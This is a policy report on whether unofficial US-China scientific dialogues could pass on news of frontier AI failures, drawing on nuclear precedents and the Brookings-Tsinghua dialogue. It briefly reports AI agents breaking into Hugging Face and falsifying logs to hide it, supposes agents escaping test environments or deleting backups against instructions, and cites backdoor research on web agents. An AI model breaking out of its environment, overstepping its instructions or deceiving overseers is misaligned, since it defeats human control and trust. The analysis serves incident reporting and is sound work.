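# Unofficial scientific dialogues between Western and Chinese AI researchers as channels for information about frontier AI risk

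## What Track II dialogues are and what they would have to carry

Track II diplomacy is unofficial discussion between experts and former officials about matters their governments find hard to discuss directly. Participants cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. Chinese and Western researchers have held such discussions about AI since 2019, and since 2023 some of the meetings have dealt mainly with the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. There has been much less official contact. The US and Chinese governments held one round of AI talks in May 2024, then none for two years until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to resume them, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In September 2026 they added a plan for a channel to report AI incidents.

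Suppose a frontier model acts against its developer's intentions or gets past its safeguards (a "model failure"), and a few researchers know about it. If officials will not tell the rival government, could the information still reach it through an unofficial meeting? That depends on how these meetings work and what kind of information is involved.

### The tracks and their rules

Joseph Montville, a US diplomat, coined the phrase "Track Two" in 1981 to distinguish unofficial contact from the work of professional diplomats. A Princeton University report that builds on his definition stresses that participants can explore solutions without having to bargain for advantage.

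Track I talks are held between governments by serving officials. Most United Nations negotiations are Track I, according to *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a primer from NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. Track II talks are unofficial and involve experts and former officials, who cannot bind their governments. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of such talks, which official negotiators later took over. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials attend in a private capacity. From 2004 to 2019, for example, serving and retired American and Chinese officials met with think-tank experts in a dialogue on nuclear strategy.

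Track 1.5 and Track II overlap in practice. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* counts as Track II participants people with no ties to government, people very close to their governments, and officials acting privately. The distinction still matters for passing on information, because officials who attend hear it firsthand, and if none attend, someone has to tell them afterwards.

Most of these meetings have similar rules, starting with a ban on attributing remarks. Many hosts use the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, applied it to a July 2026 dialogue on AI cooperation, for which it wrote the briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Other hosts keep the discussion off the record and publish only a joint text at the end. Participants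 also speak as individuals, not as representatives of institutions such as the army or a university.

Governments can disown whatever comes out of these dialogues. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the think tank's dialogue with Tsinghua University, said that governments have "total deniability" and can pick up some of the ideas or walk away. Even so, George Shultz, the former US secretary of state, worried that Track II would "confuse others as to where the United States stood", in a foreword that Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) quotes. He instructed State Department officials to intervene more than once.

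These rules make people candid, but they also remove much of what would make a report credible. A participant can tell a ministry at home that someone at the meeting described a serious failure, but cannot say who it was, and no institution vouches for the claim.

### From the meeting to a government

The clearest recent account of an idea moving from Track II dialogues to an official agreement comes from Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council. In 2022, China broke off direct talks between the US and Chinese militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. As Beran explains in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR story from September 2026, US officials then used Track II dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what rank and on which topics. They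 then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed at their 2023 summit in Woodside, California, to restart the talks.

This is good evidence that the route exists, since Beran was the official at one end of it. But the idea began inside a government, and the unofficial dialogue was a place to try it out. It was also a proposal, and a proposal loses little by being anonymous and deniable, because the other side can judge it on its merits. A factual claim, such as that a certain model escaped from its test environment, is worth acting on only if it is true, and a listener who cannot check it has to judge it by who makes it. Beran's example is therefore weaker evidence that news of a model failure could travel the same route.

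Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, goes further in the same story, saying that the two presidents' 2024 agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control "was only possible" through years of quiet Track II work. He took part in such dialogues, so he knows them firsthand but may also overrate them, and there is no way to test whether the agreement would have happened without them. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, is more guarded. He says the talks can gain time and prepare the ground, but need some support from both governments to work at all.

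Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, found a similar split when he asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for official AI safety talks. Veterans of official US–China dialogues gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive discussion: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. People involved in Track II work on AI safety were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Failed negotiations may have made the veterans too pessimistic, or the Track II participants may be too hopeful because they have experienced fewer failures. It seems wise to discount the participants' optimism somewhat.

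Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), also by Concordia, listed 8 Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI since 2022, only 2 of them focused on frontier safety. The two counts may use different criteria, so the growth is only roughly known. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The Safe AI Forum, a US-based organisation, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) for senior scientists. In March 2026 its researchers also met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare domestic rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay.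 The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund hold a dialogue on the digital economy that covers AI, as does an economic dialogue run by CSIS. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a spring 2026 trip to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control, the situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

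### Five kinds of information

A channel that handles one kind of risk information easily may be useless for another, so it helps to keep five kinds apart.

Shared definitions are the most modest thing these dialogues would have to carry. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) reports that participants agreed the Chinese word 安全, which covers both "safety" and "security", does not map cleanly onto American usage. They took American talk of "AI security" to centre on weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. The English terms are not settled either. A year earlier, Concordia AI had used "safety" for accidents and misuse, and "security" for the protection of AI systems against attack. An official in Beijing told of an "AI security incident" might reasonably picture either a stolen model or one that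 was out of human control.

Published findings hardly need a dialogue to reach researchers in other countries. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety with substantial Chinese authorship in the six months before May 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. In one of them, researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI planted hidden triggers (backdoors) in agents built on language models and had substantial success against agents that shop on the web. Anyone with the skill can read such a paper and try the attack. A meeting draws attention to the paper and gives participants a chance to question its author.

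Test methods are harder to share, though governments seem fairly ready to discuss them. A method here means the whole procedure for measuring a danger, including which tasks the testers set, what tools the model gets, whether its safeguards are switched on, and how the testers score the result. Without these details, a statement from one country that a model passed is of little use to the other. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for work on mutual international recognition of evaluation results at the first meeting of a working group he chairs. The digital-economy participants thought interoperable evaluation methods were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that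 he expected the official talks to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release.

In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Another developer would want to know how the agents got out, which safeguards failed, and whether a different model would do the same. Until somebody publishes the answers, only the companies involved and those they choose to tell can know them.

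Urgent notification is a message that a particular harmful or dangerous event has happened, sent soon enough for the recipient to act. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, argues that if agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Official crisis lines may also go unanswered. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on such a line, but the Chinese military did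 not connect the call.

### Why governments hold it back

Rivalry is the obvious reason for both sides to withhold information. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan treats the technology as a height to be seized. A candid account of a model's failure also reveals what the model can do and where its defences are weak. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that former US officials recommend talks partly because they offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument is public, so it gives Beijing good reason to say little. An article on the Tsinghua CISS website describes the main obstacle to official cooperation as more political than technical.

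Secrecy rules also prevent officials from freely discussing classified results with foreign counterparts. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how the US government began to build a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities under an executive order of June 2026.

Governments often do not have the information. Edelman points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is largely a private invention over which no state has a monopoly. As a result, Triolo notes, each government would need a domestic system that obliges its own companies to report serious incidents before it could notify the other of them. This is the best argument for involving people outside government, but it does not show that Track II meetings include the right people.

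### Five questions

A meeting can carry news of a model failure only if the answer to each of five questions is yes.

1. Does anyone present know of the failure? A distinguished computer scientist may know no more about last month's incident at a company than a newspaper reader does. The digital-economy participants recommended in 2025 that AI companies join such dialogues, and that leading laboratories and safety experts hold a separate one on loss of control.

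2. May they tell it? The Chatham House rule protects a speaker from being quoted. It does not release an employee from a confidentiality agreement or anyone from a secrecy law.

3. Will they be believed? The China Focus essay notes that Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is offering independent analysis or a message from the state. Suspicion runs the other way as well: Kimmel expects that Beijing may take proposals for restraint as a covert way to contain China's rise.

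4. Can it reach someone able to act? The Asia Society analysis finds that no single US institution clearly owns model evaluation, release decisions or risk-reduction diplomacy with China, and that China has a parallel problem. A participant with something important to pass on may not know whom to ring. Some participants also told NPR that the Trump administration takes less interest in their dialogues than its predecessors did.

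5. Will it arrive in time? The digital-economy dialogue met in October 2024 and again in October 2025. That is often enough to settle the meaning of a word. For an agent loose in a hospital's network it is hopeless, unless the participants know each other well enough to telephone between meetings and are willing to do so.

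## How nuclear scientists passed safety information between rivals

The scientists who signed a statement on AI risk in Beijing in 2024 cited the Cold War as a precedent, when American and Soviet scientists met to look for ways to avoid nuclear war. The best known of those meetings are the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. They began in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of the hydrogen bomb.

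Participants came as individuals, as they do in the AI dialogues. They wrote papers, discussed them in working groups and issued a public statement at the end. A Continuing Committee kept the group going between conferences. Pugwash's newsletters (1963, 1965) include a press statement, a list of participants, a working group's report and summaries of papers on disarmament and biological warfare. Outsiders could learn who had attended and what the group had concluded, but not what each participant had said.

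### The sealed seismic stations

In 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on how to police underground explosions. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains the technical problem. A buried explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so distant seismographs should all record an upward first movement. In an earthquake, some record a downward one. But Western experts pointed out in 1958 that a country could disguise an explosion by switching a few wires in its own seismographs. They wanted stations that the host country did not control, and inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders feared that the inspectors would spy.

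At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed automatic seismographs in sealed "black boxes", which could be placed on Soviet soil without resident foreign staff.

Heads of government were discussing the idea within weeks. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, raised it in a letter to President Kennedy on 28 September. Kennedy replied that the Pugwash suggestions were "worthy of intensive development", though his scientists wanted many more stations than the two or three Khrushchev had mentioned (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*). In November the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that the boxes might reduce the number of unexplained tremors, but that they would be awkward to service in large numbers and someone might interfere with them (Hansard, 1962). By December the Soviet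 government was offering to accept three boxes and give international personnel access to them (Hansard, 19 December).

The idea quickly reached people who could act on it, but Khrushchev and Kennedy disagreed about whose it was. Khrushchev took it for a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy had himself singled out two British scientists in the autumn, yet in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) he wrote that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. He added that the American signatories had spoken only for themselves, had not consulted responsible officials and included no seismologist. George Shultz later complained of this sort of confusion.

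The boxes did not lead to a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev agreed in January 1963 to move two of them, and the Office of the Historian's *January 1963* lists the American negotiator's comments on automatic stations among the papers of a meeting that month. The two governments found it harder to agree on the number of inspections. The Soviet Union would accept two or three a year, while the United States had lowered its demand from 12–20 to 8–10. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

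It is doubtful how much of this was Pugwash's doing. Its own newsletter carried an item entitled "Is Pugwash becoming Sterile?" in October 1963. An official US panel had recommended unmanned stations in March 1959, three and a half years before the London meeting, and the conference added the signatures of three Soviet scientists. If Kennedy's information was right, Moscow may have used the meeting to float an offer, much as American officials used Track II dialogues after 2022 to float the resumption of military talks. There were other unofficial channels, too. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, twice went to Khrushchev as Kennedy's emissary in 1962 and 1963, and the historian Allen Pietrobon (2016) considers his role important and previously overlooked. With several channels open at once, it is hard to say how much any one of them contributed to the treaty.

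Rivals accepted factual claims less readily than proposals, even when governments made the claims officially. In March 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of TNT underground and reported that the tremor was as strong as one from a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, refused to accept this because the Russians had given no "confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales have since estimated that the Soviet figure was about right.

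Neither side knew some other important facts. A US Air Force seismologist testified in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. The true number turned out to be roughly zero. More candour would not have corrected the estimate, because there had been very few underground tests to learn from.

### Coded locks for Moscow, none for Beijing

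Permissive action links are a closer parallel to AI safety than seismographs, since they make the dangerous technology itself safer. They are locks that prevent anyone without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting them to its weapons in Europe under Kennedy. It also stood to gain if the Soviet Union did something similar, because a Soviet warhead in the hands of thieves or mutineers could have started a war that neither government wanted.

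The United States passed on the idea of locks for nuclear weapons through a public speech. John McNaughton, general counsel of the Defense Department, referred to them at the University of Michigan in December 1962. A Soviet reader could learn that the locks existed, what they were for and that the Americans thought them worth having, but not how to build a good one. It is hard to know how much difference the speech made, because Soviet engineers could have thought of a lock themselves.

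In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of how states share nuclear safety technology, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers an explanation of why this kind of transfer can work. Some safety knowledge is useful as a general idea, which can be shared in a speech and which a competent recipient can develop alone. Other knowledge is of little use without close contact between the technical experts on each side, which requires that the experts trust each other and that their governments are willing to let them talk.

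Harold Agnew, who had directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory until 1979, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Agnew's hosts asked for help with permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, and that he took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The department's reading of the treaty seems strained, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them but counts China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, as a state that already has them.

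The subject came up again in the 1990s, when Chinese weapons scientists made overtures about warhead safety and security. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, wanted to include weapons safety in a wider programme of cooperation, but the State Department confined the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. Hecker attributes this to worries in Washington about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

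Ding's distinction helps explain why Moscow and Beijing were treated differently. The Chinese asked for permissive action links by name, so they already knew that coded locks existed. They wanted technical help, and advising on a lock that a thief cannot bypass soon leads to discussing what is inside the warhead. The refusal may have achieved little. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had already helped China with the locks.

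RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the same worry to AI, that helping to make Chinese systems safer might also make them more capable. It suggests that Washington might do better to discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting instead of technical matters. But incident reports can be technical too. A general report that an agent got out of its test environment would be enough for a rival laboratory to check its own test environments. An explanation of exactly how the agent got out would help that laboratory more, but it would also help anyone who wanted to repeat the escape.

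### The exchanges between weapons laboratories

The American and Chinese weapons laboratories came into contact largely through Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close and little-known ties to the Chinese weapons programme. He arranged Agnew's visit to Lop Nur, and another in 1990 by five Americans. Three of the five were associated with foreign intelligence analysis, and according to Hecker the Chinese knew it. When Hecker was planning a trip in 1994, Yang advised him to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". As a scientist he could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs the country's warheads, but as an official he would have to go through the defence bureaucracy.

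In May 1994 Hecker and his colleagues wrote to Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, that their contacts with Chinese scientists suggested China relied more on careful handling of its warheads than on safe design. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, so an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at a single point could produce a significant nuclear yield. This is the closest parallel in the nuclear precedent to news of an AI model failure, because scientists learned of a serious weakness in a rival's technology and told an official who could act on it. However, they had to infer the weakness from conversations, and they were telling their own government about the other side's problem.

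The candour also had limits. When Hecker visited CAEP's headquarters in Mianyang that October, his hosts said they needed a few more nuclear tests for safety improvements. CAEP carried out a test at Lop Nur that week without his knowledge. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose history of the programme Hecker cites, says the test was meant to demonstrate the principles of more advanced warheads.

Formal cooperation brought more money and much more supervision. Officials from six US departments and agencies sat on the group that oversaw it. Workshops started in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. They covered the protection and accounting of nuclear materials, the verification of agreements, export controls, and energy and the environment. The most important event was a demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials a complete system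 for guarding nuclear material. Hecker complains that in the process Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers, who knew most about the dangers of the weapons themselves.

### The Cox Report and what survived it

A committee of the US House of Representatives led by Christopher Cox then ended the exchanges. It began investigating the transfer of missile and space technology by American satellite companies in 1998, and widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories that October. In 1995, a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a submarine missile warhead. In its January 1999 report, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. Press coverage focused on Los Alamos, where the government dismissed a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors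 never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage. The panel thought Chinese designers had more likely used it to inform their own work than to copy American warheads. But it also urged a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, which it thought might be valuable for safety and nonproliferation. Scholars at Stanford University found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox Report. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos for most of the period in question and so is not a neutral witness, writes that nobody has ever proved the allegations of Chinese espionage there.

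The exchanges ended anyway, when US agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact with the Chinese and Beijing broke off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. In late 2003 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, Linton Brooks, wrote to propose a fresh start. General Qian Shaojun, who led Chinese weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks got the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Civilian cooperation recovered, and the two countries improved the protection of radioactive materials at 11 Chinese facilities before the 2008 Olympics, but the weapons laboratories never resumed their exchange.

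Unofficial meetings did better. CAEP had kept meeting American academics throughout, and Hecker renewed his old contacts after he moved to Stanford in 2005. He says that his Chinese colleagues at first told him nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and that it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes the later work, which ran from 2014 to 2020 and included security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Hecker also went to North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010, and after each trip he compared notes in Beijing with Hu Side, a former head of CAEP. Hecker had seen the North Korean sites, and Hu could compare them with the early Chinese programme. Both sides told their governments what they had learned.

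In that exchange, experts from rival countries passed on real information about a nuclear danger through unofficial talks. The information concerned a third country, though, so neither man had to admit to a failure at home. Hecker briefed every administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's, but concedes that his assessments had little effect on US policy. Such meetings continue. NTI (2026) reports that it held a dialogue on nuclear security with two Chinese organisations outside Beijing in July 2026, when official engagement on the subject had stalled.

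### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear explosions shake the ground far beyond a country's borders. Governments never built the network of monitoring stations that negotiators had discussed in Geneva, but by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Governments could therefore check some of what they told each other. By contrast, no instrument in Beijing will detect that a model in California has bypassed its safeguards during a private test.

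The larger difference is who holds the information. The weapons scientists worked for states, which owned the weapons and the secrets and could decide to share them. An official could describe the American locks in a public speech. After his October trip, Hecker sent Curtis a detailed report and discussed it with him in person. The head of CAEP could approve foreign visits himself.

People inside a company are usually the first to know about an AI failure, so a dialogue of eminent professors and former officials could resemble the Pugwash conferences but include no one who had seen the logs from such a failure.

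## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

In Brookings' 2025 webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's CISS, described how the dialogue began. CISS held a session on AI governance at its World Peace Forum in July 2019. Afterwards, Brookings asked the hosts, who included a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October.

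Chris Meserole helped found the dialogue while he was at Brookings. He worried that the United States and China would each see the other investing in military AI and invest more in response, until they drifted into a conflict that neither wanted. The two countries had very little contact in which to explain what they were building. He and his colleagues chose a two-country format because they thought useful norms on nuclear weapons had started between the superpowers and then spread to other countries.

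The dialogue had reached its eleventh round by January 2025 and its fourteenth by June 2026, according to a set of papers by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The teams meet in neutral countries, but met online during the pandemic. Rounds took place in Munich in February 2024, 2025 and 2026, and in Dubai in November 2025. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists the funders as the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. Colin Kahl, an undersecretary of defense under President Biden, has led the American delegation since about 2023. Xiao is listed first in the published list of the Chinese team, and Da Wei, who directs CISS, spoke alongside Kahl in Dubai.

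For the first few years the teams published nothing. Meserole thinks this reduced the pressure, and that dinners and side conversations before the pandemic made the later online rounds possible. Xiao says new sanctions made the meetings harder, but they continued.

War games helped the participants talk about accidents without accusing anyone. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, began with short hypothetical cases and later put Americans and Chinese on the same team. She wrote the cases so that even she could not tell which country had suffered the accident. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and she found that each side's choices showed what it feared most.

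### One term, two definitions

The teams found early on that they used the same words for different things. Xiao was encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers had published in 2022 after ten years of work. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reports that the Chinese team proposed 64 AI terms and the American team 42, and that the two teams reached a joint interpretation of 25. In Munich in February 2024 they discussed the first six, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality".

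Each side drafted its own definitions rather than trying to write shared ones. It drew on its government's documents where it could and published the results separately. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) came out that August, and the American team added nine terms in March 2025. The Chinese side published three reports, the later ones on risk. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the teams proposed 20 risk terms in Munich and that each side then defined nine of them. Dong Ting, who joined the Chinese working group in 2023, said in the 2025 Brookings webinar that the aim was to understand "why we define things differently".

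"Loss of control" is the most important term for reporting a model failure. The American glossary uses it for cases where humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, and lists misalignment (the system pursues goals its makers did not intend), deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes.

The Chinese entry, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is by Li Qiang, a scholar of military law. He found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he built one from the ordinary meaning of "control". Under his definition, control is lost if people cannot effectively oversee the system and intervene, which is close to the American version, but also if the system merely fails to operate "in accordance with human-intended objectives". The entry also includes terrorists using a model to learn how to make nuclear, biological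 or chemical weapons, even though the model may be doing exactly what its user asks.

Suppose a Chinese company tells an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes the backups too. An engineer notices and shuts it down within a minute. This was a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the agent departed from what people intended, but not under the American one, because the engineer was watching and could stop it. If a Chinese participant told an American colleague about a "loss of control" at a company in Shenzhen, the American might well imagine a system that nobody could switch off, and would probably describe it that way to officials in Washington.

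The opposite mistake could be worse. An American AI agent might break into a Chinese network against its instructions while its operators watched and could have stopped it. An American who then said there had been no loss of control would be telling the truth by the American definition, but a Chinese official who later learned the facts would probably think it was a lie. If the two governments ever promised to notify each other of every loss of control, China would formally owe many more notifications than the United States.

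A sensible report would therefore omit the label and say what the system did, whether anyone could stop it and whether it was still running. The glossaries are useful because they let readers see this in advance, but they have not settled the matter. Both teams were still working on "loss of control" in Dubai, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They discussed it again in Munich the following February, the month after the Chinese entry appeared (Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026)).

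The term "human control" is just as difficult. The American glossary sets three conditions for meaningful human control of a weapon: operators must make conscious decisions, they must have enough information to judge whether the action is lawful, and the weapon must be properly tested and its users trained. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) says that the phrase is not an official military term and comes from scholars' papers.

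### The nuclear statement of November 2024

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, quotes the statement in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) and calls it the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI.

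The American team had published the same principle seven months earlier, in April 2024, when Brookings listed what the two teams agreed on. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on proportionate force, and should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also agreed that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl told the 2025 webinar he was proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle the two teams had agreed on. Forrest went further and traced the presidents' agreement to the glossary.

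Jack Shanahan, the retired general who told NPR that the agreement was only possible because of years of Track II work, had described that work in more detail before the Lima summit, in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). He said he joined a US–China dialogue in about 2020, just after retiring as the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in print. The American participants met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to report back afterwards. Another former official in the group, speaking anonymously, thought AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the 2023 summit without Track II.

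This testimony is useful for showing how participants brief a government, but it is weaker evidence about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue because DefenseScoop does not name the organisers of the Thailand meeting and Shanahan's later remark to NPR credited Track II dialogues in general.

The timing also makes the claim harder to prove, because Washington held the position well before April 2024. Shanahan's own *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) cites a 2022 working paper in which the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though it did not mention AI. A draft American declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the final version left it out. In June 2023 Sullivan announced that the White House would seek a global accord against letting AI authorise a nuclear strike without a human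 in the decision (Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). That November, before Biden and Xi met in California, a Hong Kong newspaper reported that they were about to pledge to ban AI from the control of nuclear warheads, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). They agreed only to hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva the following May.

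Officials kept working on the subject after the dialogue published its list. In June 2024 Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said China might be willing to discuss AI in nuclear command even though it would not discuss the size of its arsenal (The Washington Times (2024)). Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing in August.

The Chinese record does little to explain why Beijing agreed. The interim report that Tsinghua CISS published in April 2024 describes progress on AI risks, terminology, military scenarios and governance, but does not mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese team may have thought the subject too sensitive to publish, or it may have mattered less to them than to the Americans.

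The case that the dialogue caused the statement would be stronger if a Chinese counterpart to Sarah Beran, briefed by the team, said that the briefing changed what Beijing would accept. It would also help to find a memo from the dialogue in the negotiators' files, especially if its wording appeared in the Lima text, or evidence that Chinese officials refused the statement's wording before a particular round and accepted it afterwards. Kahl and Forrest offered no such evidence in the webinar.

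The dialogue plausibly helped. Well-connected Chinese experts had spent years discussing the idea with Americans and could tell Beijing that it was not a trap. But Kahl had served in the administration that made the 2022 promise, so the principle may have originally come from the US government. The evidence seems to support saying that the dialogue "contributed to" the outcome, but not that it "prepared" it.

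The statement is also narrow. Shanahan points out that machines launching weapons is the danger governments understand best and can most easily forbid. He worries more about AI in sensors, intelligence analysis and ordinary military networks, where an error could mislead a president who does not know that AI shaped the briefing. The two countries agreed that a human must decide, but that agreement does not require either to tell the other about such an error.

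### A malfunction that looks like an attack

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication by members of both delegations, takes up that problem. It contains a paper by Melanie Sisson, a Brookings scholar, and replies from Kahl, Xiao and Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao. Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis may start with a technical failure or a government's decision, but the other country sees only what the weapon or platform does and the damage that follows, so it has to choose a response without knowing which kind of cause was behind it.

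Xiao applies this worry to AI in general in the June 2026 papers. She warns that governments may increasingly see system failures as "hostile intent", because more autonomous and opaque systems make it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. She thinks cyber incidents are especially easy to misread. She wants the two countries to strengthen communication about major AI incidents and to discuss evaluation and safety testing together.

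Telling the other side that a strike was an accident may not work. The dialogue that DefenseScoop describes tested this in a role-play in which one country's weapon hit another country's aircraft and killed the pilot. The first country had not intended the strike and blamed the algorithm. The participants quickly concluded that, in a tense moment, nobody would believe such an explanation from either side.

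They then began to draft standards for investigating accidents, and the Americans hoped to finalise them in Thailand. Neither country would let the other's investigators lead an inquiry into its military, so each would need some other reason to trust that the inquiry had found the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed. Shared standards seem promising because, provided they are in place before an accident, a report's credibility would depend on a procedure both sides already knew, and much less on who delivered it.

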